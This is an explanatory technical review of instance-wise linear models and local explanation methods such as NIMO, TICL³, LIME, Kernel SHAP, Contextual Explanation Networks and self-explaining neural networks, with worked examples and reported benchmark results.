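Averaging the absolute contributions, as Kadra and colleagues do to rank features, prevents this cancellation. Half of the patients took the drug, so its average absolute contribution is 5. But a drug that improved every treated patient by 10 points would also average 5, so the ranking would not distinguish it from one that harms half of the people who take it. Averaging can also hide large but rare effects. A feature that adds 50 points for one person in a hundred and nothing for the rest averages 0.5, so it ranks below a feature that adds 1 point for everyone.

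A histogram of the drug's coefficients would show the two groups, but someone would have to think of splitting the patients by age to explain them.

Another summary is the *marginal effect at the mean*, the rate at which the output changes with a feature when every feature has its average value. It describes a single point, which may not resemble any real case. Half the patients in the drug trial are old, so the average patient is "half old", which no real patient is. For this average patient, the units in the two-unit network from the first section cancel exactly, so the drug has no effect on the output.

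### NIMO: one set of coefficients, adjusted for each case

*NIMO* presents a model that researchers at the University of Basel designed around the marginal effect at the mean. Its equation is

f(x) = β₀ + Σⱼ xⱼ βⱼ (1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)), with gⱼ(0) = 0

The coefficients βⱼ are the same for every input. A single neural network computes the correction gⱼ for each feature j from x₋ⱼ, all the features except the j-th. It receives the input with the j-th value set to zero, plus a code for j. Subtracting its output for an all-zero input ensures that gⱼ(0) = 0.

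The rate at which the output changes with xⱼ has two parts:

βⱼ(1 + gⱼ(x₋ⱼ)) + Σᵢ xᵢ βᵢ · (rate at which gᵢ changes with xⱼ)

where the sum runs over the other features. In the average case, where every standardised feature is zero, the correction gⱼ is zero, every term of the sum contains a zero xᵢ, and only βⱼ remains. So βⱼ is exactly the marginal effect at the mean. For other cases, the sum is the effect that xⱼ has through the coefficients of other features.

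Training uses a shortcut called *parameter elimination*. If the network is held fixed, the model is an ordinary linear regression on the adjusted features xⱼ(1 + gⱼ), and a formula gives the best coefficients directly. With B for the table of adjusted features, y for the correct answers and a penalty of strength λ on the squared coefficients, it is

β = (BᵀB + λI)⁻¹ Bᵀy

Substituting this formula into the training objective leaves only the network's weights to adjust. To get coefficients of exactly zero, the researchers replace the single λ with a separate penalty for each coefficient. At the optimum, this is equivalent to an L1 penalty.

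They first tried the model on a toy problem with 200 training examples, generated from

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)) + noise

and a third variable that has no effect. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. NIMO recovered the coefficients 3, −3 and 0 as well as the shape of both corrections. The data have the same form as the model, so this mainly confirms that the training works. It also gives an idea of how little a marginal effect at the mean may say about other cases. The rate of change with x₁ is 3 at the mean, but by the same equation it is about −3 when x₂ is −0.5 and about 9 when x₂ is 0.5.

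In NIMO, a feature cannot affect its own coefficient, so the model cannot fit a curve to a single variable, which a GAM does well. On data generated from x₁² + x₂² + x₃², NIMO's mean squared error was 5.34, compared with 5.31 for a linear regression and 1.03 for LassoNet, a less restricted neural model. Adding squares and products as extra features reduced the error to 1.01 for both NIMO and the linear regression.

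NIMO can only approximate the product x₁x₂. The product is zero whenever either variable is zero, so an exact match would require both of NIMO's shared coefficients to be zero. The corrections only multiply those coefficients, so the model's output would then always be zero. NIMO can get close with, for example, β₁ = 0.01 and a correction of 100x₂, but a reader of the shared coefficients would then conclude that x₁ hardly matters.

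On real data, the results depended on how nonlinear the data were. For 442 diabetes patients, all methods, including the linear one, predicted disease progression about equally well. On Boston house prices, NIMO clearly beat the linear regression and did about as well as the other nonlinear models. It did best on a dataset of 21,263 superconductors with 81 features.

The researchers also compared two rankings of NIMO's features, one by shared coefficient and one by average SHAP value over the whole dataset. The rankings were identical on the diabetes data. On the Boston data, access to highways ranked first by shared coefficient but fifth by SHAP, and the share of lower-status residents ranked fourth by shared coefficient but first by SHAP. Both datasets contain strongly correlated features, which makes any ranking less certain.

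### TICL³: a shared equation plus a local one

NIMO multiplies its shared coefficients by a correction, whereas TICL³ adds the coefficients of a local model to those of a shared one. Both of TICL³'s models are *ElasticNets*, linear models with an L1 penalty and a penalty on the squared coefficients.

In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, both fits approximate the predictions of a pretrained network, TabICLv2. The paper's method, TICL³, divides the training rows into five groups and uses TabICLv2 to predict each group's labels from the other four groups, so that no row's own label affects its prediction. For a new case, TICL³ picks the 400 training rows whose internal representations in TabICLv2 are most similar to the new case's, and gives the closest rows the most weight in the local fit.

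Keeping the common and local coefficients separate lets a reader see how far a person's equation departs from the common one. But the common equation does not hold for everyone, because the local coefficients can cancel or reverse any of its terms.

A theorem limits how far TICL³'s linear scores can be from TabICLv2's predictions. This gap stays small if the shared model's errors are similar among similar rows, if the 400 rows are close to the new case, and if TabICLv2 behaves consistently when given four fifths of the training data or all of it. The limit grows with the distance between the case and the centre of its neighbours, and it grows faster if the penalty on squared coefficients is weak. At the penalty strength that TICL³ uses, a distance of 1 makes the limit about 12 times as large, so the guarantee is loose. The theorem does not establish whether TabICLv2's predictions are correct.

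The gap between TICL³ and TabICLv2 averaged 1.1 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across four collections of datasets. In a separate test on ten datasets, the researchers removed the shared equation and kept only the local one. Accuracy was then 90.2%, slightly above the full model's 89.9%, so the shared equation does not seem to help prediction. It does help explanation, because without it 32% of cases got an equation in which every contribution was zero, and with it none did.

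### The case for one rule

Rudin argues that people should use models they can understand as a whole for high-stakes decisions, and calls it a myth that such models are necessarily less accurate. The best-known example, a list of three rules, predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A judge can also see at once that the list ignores how serious the current crime is, and can consider that separately.

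*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that black-box models are hard for the people they affect to examine and question, even with explanations attached.

Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. When outcomes are noisy, complicated models tend to do worse on new data, which leads modellers to use simpler ones. Noise also means that many different models predict about equally well, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. The argument does not apply in the same way when the input determines the answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph, and Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate there. The argument also does not favour plain linear models, which Rudin considers too simple for most problems, though sparse GAMs and small decision trees usually suffice.

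IMN's results fit this distinction. Among the results in the previous section, its largest gain over logistic regression was on jungle chess, where the position determines the outcome. On census incomes and blood donations, where people with the same recorded data can have different outcomes, it did only slightly better than logistic regression, or worse.

The evaluations of TICL³ also included logistic regression and EBMs. This allows a rough comparison of one linear equation for all cases (logistic regression), one set of curves for all cases (EBMs) and a separate equation for each case (TICL). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

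| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

In every collection, replacing each variable's straight line with a curve raised accuracy more than replacing the curves with separate equations. The second change added between 0.8 and 3.8 points, and some of that gain may have come from imitating TabICLv2 rather than from the separate equations. The EBMs ran with fixed settings and without terms for pairs of variables, which probably lowered their accuracy.

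Terms for pairs of variables seem to matter. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a spline-based GA²M on all 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark, and it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. In their trials, curves for single variables had done worse, and terms for three variables brought no significant improvement. When they removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested on those regions, the GA²M lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a leading method that combines decision trees.

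*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed earlier results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found that neither generalised additive models (GAMs) nor neural networks performed better overall. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and with more variables, but this advantage shrank over time. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy where interactions among many variables dominate.

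For tables of noisy data about people, the evidence mostly supports Rudin, as long as "one rule" can include curves and a few pairs of features. Rudin's objection to black boxes applies only partly to instance-wise linear models, because their equations make the predictions but a black-box network chooses the coefficients. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For an instance-wise linear model of tabular data, the natural comparison would be a GA²M. If separate equations gain less than a point, as they did over EBMs on BeyondArena, the gain seems too small to justify giving up a rule that Maria and Jonas could both check.

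## How this differs from LIME and other local surrogates

Someone with an accurate black-box model may want to keep it rather than replace it with an instance-wise linear model. They can fit a separate linear equation, called a *local surrogate*, that imitates the black-box model near one input. As in an instance-wise linear model, the coefficients apply to a single case, but the black-box model doesn't use them to make its prediction. The surrogate's output can therefore differ from the prediction it should explain.

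### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method for fitting local surrogates. LIME is model-agnostic, meaning it works with any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

LIME divides an input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image. Each component becomes a feature that equals 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is missing. For a text, LIME then takes four steps:

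1. It makes thousands of copies of the text and removes random words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It weights each copy by how closely it resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear equation with only a few words to the recorded outputs.

In the original text every feature equals 1, so a word's coefficient is also its contribution.

The fitted equation g is the one that minimises

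Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and f(z) is the model's output for it. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for equations with at most K words and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with an L1-penalised regression and then fits their coefficients without the penalty.

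The weight π(z) comes from a function called the *kernel*:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ is the *kernel width*. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ gets 0.02. A small σ therefore restricts the fit to copies that closely resemble the original.

With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 decision trees took less than 3 seconds on a laptop. For a large image network, it took about 10 minutes.

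### One output or a whole neighbourhood

The function f(x) = x² at x = 1 shows how a fitted line differs from an exact equation. The outputs at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4. With equal weights, the least-squares line through these points is 2x − 1/3. Its slope of 2 is the true slope of x² at 1, but the line predicts 5/3 there, while the model's output is 1. With the points 0.9, 1 and 1.1, the slope is still 2 and the error falls to about 0.007.

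The instance-wise linear form θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x gives exactly 1. Its coefficient is also 1, which is only half the slope, because raising x raises the coefficient too. A reader who keeps the coefficient at 1 and changes x to 1.1 gets the wrong answer:

| Equation for x = 1 | Value at 1 | Value at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, x² | 1 | 1.21 |
| Line fitted to 0, 1 and 2 | 1.667 | 1.867 |
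| Line fitted to 0.9, 1 and 1.1 | 1.007 | 1.207 |
| Instance-wise equation with its coefficient held at 1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The surrogate's fitted line approximates the model across a neighbourhood, while the instance-wise equation gives a single output exactly. An equation can do both, as the tangent 2x − 1 does by matching the model's output and slope at x = 1, but an instance-wise linear model has to be designed or trained to produce the tangent.

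### How wide the neighbourhood is

LIME's coefficients depend on the kernel width, sometimes so strongly that a coefficient changes sign. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of short texts. It gives "not good" a score of −2, "good" alone 3, "not" alone −1 and an empty text 0. To explain the score for "not good", LIME fits a linear equation with an intercept to these four texts. In the table, the squared distance is the number of missing words, so the kernel multiplies a text's weight by a fixed factor for each missing word.

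| Weight factor per missing word | Intercept | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" | Equation's score for "not good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very wide kernel) | 1.00 | −3.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | −3.67 | +0.33 | −1.56 |
| 0.1 (narrow kernel) | 3.31 | −4.64 | −0.64 | −1.97 |

Adding "good" to "not" lowers the score by 1, but adding it to an empty text raises the score by 3. The narrow kernel gives most of the weight to the first change, and the wide kernel weights both equally. Neither coefficient is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know the kernel width can't tell whether "good" raises or lowers the score.

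The problem also occurs when the model is linear. On tabular data, LIME usually divides each variable's range into four bins, and a feature equals 1 if a random sample falls into the same bin as the original case. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) calculates the coefficients that a slightly simplified version of this procedure gives for linear models. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that variable, so variables the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

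However, the factor that multiplies the slope differs between variables. Garreau and von Luxburg tested a model with ten variables that outputs 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignores the rest. Its two slopes are equally steep, but with a kernel width of 1, the surrogate's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ was zero, while that of x₁ was not. This happens when the weighted samples have the same average x₂ inside the box as outside it, so comparing the two groups shows no effect of x₂. The surrogate's output for the explained case also generally differed from the model's, even though the model was linear.

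Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, then analysed LIME's default software. When the model being explained is linear, the software also gives coefficients proportional to the model's, but it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees.

Chance also affects LIME's explanations because it removes components or draws samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the sources of uncertainty. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model the coefficients stabilize as the number of samples grows. But more samples don't help with choosing the kernel width, and the two researchers knew of no well-founded rule for choosing it. LIME also requires a choice of distance measure, and *RL-LIM* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) notes that simple distances can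 fit the model poorly and that the result can depend heavily on how the variables are scaled. Similar inputs can also get different explanations, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured for LIME and for their own self-explaining networks.

### Making the contributions add up

None of the three equations for "not good" reproduces the model's score of −2. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, eliminate this error by changing the weights. Their method, Kernel SHAP, drops the complexity penalty. If an input has M components and a copy keeps s of them, the copy's weight is

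π = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s components out of M. For the complete input (s = M) and the empty one (s = 0), the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the equation must match the model exactly in both cases. The intercept is then the output for the empty input, and the contributions add up to the difference between that output and the prediction. In practice, a program can impose these two conditions directly and never has to handle infinite weights.

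For "not good", Kernel SHAP gives an intercept of 0 and contributions of −3 for "not" and +1 for "good", which add up to −2. These contributions are Shapley values, meaning the average change each word makes over all the orders in which the words could be added. "Good" adds 3 when it is added first and subtracts 1 when it is added after "not", so its average is +1.

Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The contributions must add up to the prediction, and a component missing from the input must contribute nothing. The third condition, *consistency*, is that if the model changes so that a component's effect grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its contribution must not fall. LIME's usual kernels don't guarantee all three.

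The new weights no longer measure closeness. With ten components, a copy missing one component and a copy with only one left both have a weight of 0.1, while a copy with five has a weight of about 0.0014. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that these weights divide nonlinear effects among features quite differently from LIME's standard kernel.

Like an instance-wise linear equation, Kernel SHAP's equation is exact at the point it explains. But any function has many linear equations that are exact at a given point, so being exact doesn't make Kernel SHAP's equation part of the model's computation. Kernel SHAP's users must also choose how to represent a "missing" variable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes filling it in with reference values or averaging over the values that are likely given the variables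 still present. The two methods give the same result only if the variables are independent.

Their survey concludes that every method in this family depends on such assumptions, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. It cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers keep publishing new variants of LIME, and another survey, *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), cites versions for graphs, survival models and health data recorded over time.

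Surrogates can also hide what a model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases by race alone, yet both methods gave innocuous explanations for them. An innocuous surrogate is therefore weak evidence for an auditor who suspects a model's owner of bad faith.

### Contextual Explanation Networks

In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) criticise surrogates because the model never uses them to predict. They propose the Contextual Explanation Network (CEN), which first computes a linear equation and then uses it to predict.

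A CEN uses two sets of data about each case. The *context*, c, can be anything that a neural network can process, such as a photograph or a text. The features, x, are variables that a person can interpret. A hypernetwork called the *context encoder* turns the context into coefficients θ(c) and an intercept b(c). The score is

θ(c) · x + b(c)

and the CEN converts it into a probability, as logistic regression does. This is a varying-coefficient model in which a neural network replaces the smooth curves of the older statistical versions.

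An encoder that can output any coefficients may produce unstable equations that fit the training data too closely. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore restrict it to a *dictionary* of K linear equations, most of whose coefficients are zero. All cases share this dictionary, and training adjusts it together with the encoder. For each case, the encoder outputs K weights α₁(c), …, αₖ(c), which are never negative and add up to 1. If d₁, …, dₖ are the lists of coefficients in the dictionary, the case's own coefficients are

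θ(c) = α₁(c)d₁ + … + αₖ(c)dₖ

With one equation in the dictionary, a CEN is an ordinary linear model. With several, each coefficient must lie between the smallest and largest values for that feature in the dictionary. This partly solves the auditing problem from the previous section. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone could get an age coefficient of +5 can read the dictionary's K equations instead of studying the network. The auditor still can't see why the encoder produces a particular mix for a particular person, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

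### Urban and rural poverty in Uganda

Al-Shedivat and colleagues used a CEN to predict whether clusters of households in Uganda were poor. The context was satellite images, which an existing network had converted into 4,096 numbers. The features were 65 variables from a survey of living standards, such as the type of roof and the water source. The dictionary had 16 equations.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
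|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the images | 62.5% | 0.681 |
| Logistic regression on the survey | 75.7% | 0.822 |
| Ordinary neural network on both | 77.4% | 0.787 |
| Mixture of experts | 77.9% | 0.854 |
| CEN | 81.5% | 0.842 |

The mixture of experts has the same architecture as the CEN, but it averages the equations' predictions, whereas the CEN averages their coefficients and makes one prediction. The CEN was the most accurate and the mixture had the highest AUROC, but differences of a few points are uncertain because the dataset has only 642 clusters.

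The encoder could select from 16 equations but nearly always picked one of two. It tended to use the first in urban areas, especially around the major cities, and the second in rural areas. The coefficients for an unreliable water source and for walls of unburnt brick were quite different in the two equations. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) report the same pattern with a dictionary of 32 equations in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations*. Such a model is close to a global model with two cases, and a person could read both equations in full.

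CENs also did well on other data. On handwritten digits, a CEN that applied its equations to the pixels of a reduced image had an error rate of 0.76%, compared with 0.75% for an ordinary network and 8.00% for a single linear model. The 2020 version of *Contextual Explanation Networks* reports an error rate of 6.24% on film reviews for a CEN whose equations used a review's topics as features. The best earlier network trained on the same 25,000 labelled reviews had an error rate of 7.33%, while models pretrained on large amounts of other text reached about 4%.

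### When the context gives away the answer

A CEN can be accurate even if its equations are meaningless. If the context alone is enough to determine the answer, the encoder can use the same equation for all positive cases and another for all negative ones, so its choice of equation decides the prediction and the features no longer matter. This could happen with the digits because the encoder receives the whole image, including everything in the features.

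To detect this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues measure how uncertain the outcome remains once the equation is known. In Uganda, knowing which of the two equations the encoder had picked left 77% or 72% of the maximum uncertainty about whether a cluster was poor. Much of the prediction must therefore have come from the survey answers. Rewarding this uncertainty during training can make the network rely more on the features.

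Even without that reward, the features reduced the error by an estimated 40 to 60% on the film reviews, compared with using the context alone, but by only 10 to 20% on the digits. The equations for the reviews are therefore more trustworthy than those for the digits, although the digit model makes fewer mistakes.

### Explanations built on noise

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also tested the effect of bad features. They added random noise to the features of the digits and the film reviews but left the context clean. LIME explained an ordinary classifier that used only the context, so the noise did not affect the classifier's accuracy. LIME's surrogates, which used the noisy features, still matched the classifier almost perfectly, even when the features were practically pure noise. The CEN predicted from the noisy features, and its error rate rose with the noise. When they instead deleted a random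 part of the features, LIME's fit again stayed good and the CEN again became less accurate.

LIME probably succeeded because a surrogate only has to match the classifier close to one input. The classifier's output may hardly change there, so an intercept and a few arbitrary coefficients are enough. LIME is also designed only to imitate the classifier. But a reader would take the coefficients as reasons for the prediction, and here they belonged to features that carried almost no information.

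A good local fit is therefore not evidence that the features are relevant. A CEN's accuracy is better evidence, but not proof, because a network that can predict the answer from the context alone can be accurate even if its equations are meaningless.

### When LIME recovers a network's own coefficients

If LIME explains a CEN, there is a correct answer to compare it with, namely the coefficients that the CEN used. Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove that LIME recovers them under certain conditions:

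- There are two classes, and the log-odds are a linear function of the features.
- The encoder produces a single equation for each context, and its coefficients change by at most L times the change in the context.
- LIME draws its samples close to the case, and the proof varies the context and the features independently.
- The fit minimises the squared difference in log-odds, and the proof leaves out LIME's complexity penalty.

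As long as the context stays fixed, the log-odds are exactly linear in the features, so a linear fit finds their coefficients. Because of the limit L, small changes in the context disturb this linearity only slightly. The theorem bounds the probability that LIME's coefficients differ from the CEN's by more than t, and this bound goes to zero as t grows. The difference is small only if the samples are close to the case.

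Many instance-wise linear models do not meet the condition that context and features vary independently. In the model θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x, for example, x is both the coefficient and the feature it multiplies. At x = 1 the model's coefficient is 1, but the line LIME fits around that point has a slope of 2, and neither number is wrong. The same can happen with networks such as IMN, which compute the coefficients from the features.

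### Local fits that make the prediction

*Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (2018) presents MAPLE, which fits a linear equation for each new case and can use it either to make the prediction or to explain another model's. It fits the equation to real training cases instead of artificial copies. An ensemble of decision trees determines how similar each training case is to the new one. MAPLE then selects features and gives the most similar cases the most weight in the fit. These weights also help determine whether an explanation for one case applies to another.

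Yoon and colleagues point out that MAPLE trains its trees separately from the linear equations, so the trees may not select the training cases that give the best equation. Their own method, first called RL-LIM and later LIMIS, trains a neural network to select them. The method replaces the training labels with a black-box model's predictions. For each new case, the network estimates how useful every training case would be for fitting a local equation.

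During training, LIMIS includes each training case with a probability equal to the network's estimate. Ordinary gradient training can't handle such yes-or-no choices, so Yoon and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher when the local equation agrees more closely with the black box and uses fewer training cases. After training, LIMIS fits a linear equation for each new case, weighting the training cases by the network's estimates, and outputs both the equation and its prediction.

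In *LIMIS* (Yoon, Arik and Pfister, 2022), these predictions were nearly as accurate as the black box's on several tabular datasets. The earlier paper found that other local methods often predicted worse than a single interpretable model for all cases. TICL³ also fits local equations to a larger model's predictions.

Whether LIMIS is a surrogate depends on how people use it. If a bank bases its decision on the black box's output and shows the customer the LIMIS equation, the equation is a surrogate and may disagree with the decision. If the bank bases its decision on the output of the same equation, the model is instance-wise linear and the equation is exact, though the bank gives up a little accuracy.

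### What surrogates do well

A surrogate's main advantage is that it works on existing models. A CEN requires someone to choose a context and features and train a new network, whereas LIME can examine any model that accepts queries. LIME can also explain two unrelated models in terms of the same words, which makes them easier to compare. Once a CEN is trained, however, it produces explanations much faster. For a digit, the CEN took 0.05 milliseconds and LIME took 77.

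Surrogates also describe how the output changes when the input changes, which an equation that is exact at a single point may not do. This may be one reason Kernel SHAP scored higher for faithfulness than IMN on Kadra and colleagues' nonlinear datasets.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on small models that used at most ten words per review, so the right answer was known. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words the models used. They also describe cases where LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no patch of the image explains the label. If a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear equation approximates it well there. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and showing the result to the user.

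An approximate description can be enough to find a model's flaws. One classifier in the LIME paper distinguished texts about atheism from texts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on the usual test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these misleading words was less accurate on the usual test data (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%). When people without machine learning expertise saw explanations from both classifiers, most picked the one that did better on the web pages.

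In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using only photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 of the students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

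## Whether an equation also holds for nearby inputs

LIME fits its equation to a neighbourhood, whereas an instance-wise linear model's equation is guaranteed to hold for only one input. Many readers want to use the equation for nearby inputs too. For example, someone whose age has a coefficient of 0.3 may want to predict next year's score, and a doctor may want to apply one patient's equation to a similar patient. Reusing an equation this way can give wrong results, as it did for 16% of close neighbours in IMN's half-moon test.

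An equation is *exact at a point* if it reproduces the model's output for that input, whether or not it does so for any other. A model is *locally linear* at an input if one fixed linear equation describes it throughout a neighbourhood of that input. The function x² is not locally linear anywhere, because its slope is different at every point. A neural network whose units replace negative sums with zero is locally linear at almost every input, because its equation changes only where a unit switches on or off.

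### What the intercept absorbs

Like x² with its tangent, any differentiable function f has an equation that is exact and also has the right slopes:

f(x) = ∇f(x) · x + [f(x) − ∇f(x) · x]

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient, and the expression in brackets is an intercept. The equation is always true because it adds and subtracts the same quantity.

The intercept, however, now changes with the input. For x², the equation is 2x · x − x², where 2x is the weight and −x² is the intercept. At x = 1 the feature contributes 2 and the intercept −1, while at x = 3 the feature contributes 18 and the intercept −9. In a global linear model the intercept is the same for every input, so it cannot explain a difference between two predictions. Here it cancels half of the feature's contribution but is not attributed to any feature.

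Sometimes the intercept is the whole prediction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) discusses a function that rises with x up to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its slope is zero, so the equation that matches the slope there is 0 · x + 1.

They also prove that this problem has no general solution if an explanation consists of one number per variable. Those numbers cannot both stay the same wherever the model follows the same linear equation and contain enough information to recover the output. A linear equation in D variables has D + 1 numbers, which are D coefficients and an intercept.

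Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of a model that outputs x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1. *Integrated gradients*, a method that makes contributions add up by averaging the slopes on the way from a baseline to the input, gives contributions of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5) but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking of the variables flips, although the model uses the same equation at both points. Their own method divides the intercept among the constants inside the network's units. The contributions then add up to the output, but the reader has to interpret the ones from internal units.

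### How far the right slopes hold

Even an equation with correct slopes may hold only for inputs very close to the original. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) tested seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other models to use. They changed 1,000 photographs by increasing amounts in random directions. For each photograph, they recorded how large the change was when the encoder's response first differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%, in size or direction.

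The median departure from the linear prediction came at a typical pixel change of 0.05 to 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder. One gray level is the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and rounding to whole levels causes a typical error of 0.29. The linear prediction failed at even smaller changes in the direction to which each encoder responds most strongly. The slopes of such a network can therefore be correct but of little use for predicting the effect of changes that a person could see.

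Training can enlarge the neighbourhood in which one equation holds. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, the distance from an input to the point where a unit switches on or off is the size of the unit's sum divided by the length of the sum's gradient. If the sum is 20 and its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, the unit switches at a distance of 4. The smallest such distance over all units is a radius within which one equation provably holds. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate this radius and train networks to increase it. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), training a model to withstand small input changes reduced a measure of local nonlinearity by two orders of magnitude.

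### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted a model that behaves like a linear model around each input. In their *self-explaining neural network* (SENN), a *concept encoder* computes a small number of features h(x), a second network computes the coefficients θ(x), and an aggregation function combines the contributions. The aggregation function must not let contributions interact, and increasing a contribution must never lower the output. The experiments use a plain sum.

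For tables of data, the features are the original variables. For images, the network learns its own features, which the researchers call concepts, using an *autoencoder*. Its first half, the concept encoder, compresses the image into a few numbers, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. An extra term in the training loss pushes the encoder to use few concepts per image.

Nobody names the concepts in advance, so the researchers illustrate each one with the training images that give it the highest values. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens, and another stylised twos. In a model of colour photographs, the concepts captured dominant colours and patterns. When that model mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that a blue background had counted against "deer".

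The coefficients have to be *locally difference bounded* by the features. This means that every input x₀ has a neighbourhood and a number L such that, for every x in the neighbourhood,

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If L is 5 and the features change by 0.1, the coefficients may change by at most 0.5. If the features do not change, the coefficients must stay the same too.

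This condition is weak because L can be as large as necessary and can differ between inputs. It rules out jumps in the coefficients, but it doesn't make them equal the model's slopes. For example, the model f(x) = θ(x) · x with θ(x) = x satisfies the condition with L = 1, but its coefficient, x, is half its slope, 2x.

Training therefore uses a stricter penalty:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x)‖

- ∇f(x) lists the rates at which the output actually changes with each raw variable, such as a pixel.
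- J_h(x), the *Jacobian* of h, is a table of the rates at which each feature changes with each raw variable.
- θ(x)ᵀ J_h(x) multiplies each feature's rates by its coefficient and adds them up. It gives the rates at which the output would change if the coefficients stayed fixed.

The difference is the part of the output's change that comes from changing coefficients. By the product rule, it equals Σᵢ hᵢ(x) ∇θᵢ(x) for a plain sum without an intercept. The penalty is zero if the coefficients don't change, but also if their changes cancel out. Training minimises the sum of the prediction error, λ times this penalty, and a term for the autoencoder.

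The penalty is lower for some of the rules for x₁x₂ than for others. At (2, 3), it is 1.8 for the even split, 2 for the rule that credits only x₁, 3 for the rule that credits only x₂, and 6.3 for the rule with contributions of −6 and 12.

### What a penalty of zero implies

Suppose the features are the raw variables, the equation has no intercept, and the penalty is zero for every input. J_h(x) then drops out, because each feature changes at a rate of 1 with its own variable and 0 with the others. The coefficients must equal the gradient, so

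f(x) = ∇f(x) · x

To see what this rules out, multiply every variable by the same positive number t and consider the ratio f(tx)/t. Its rate of change with t is

(∇f(tx) · tx − f(tx)) / t²

which is zero, because the previous equation also holds for the input tx. The ratio is therefore constant, and f(tx) = t f(x). Mathematicians call such a function *homogeneous of degree one*, and the result is part of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. It applies wherever multiplying an allowed input by a positive number gives another allowed input.

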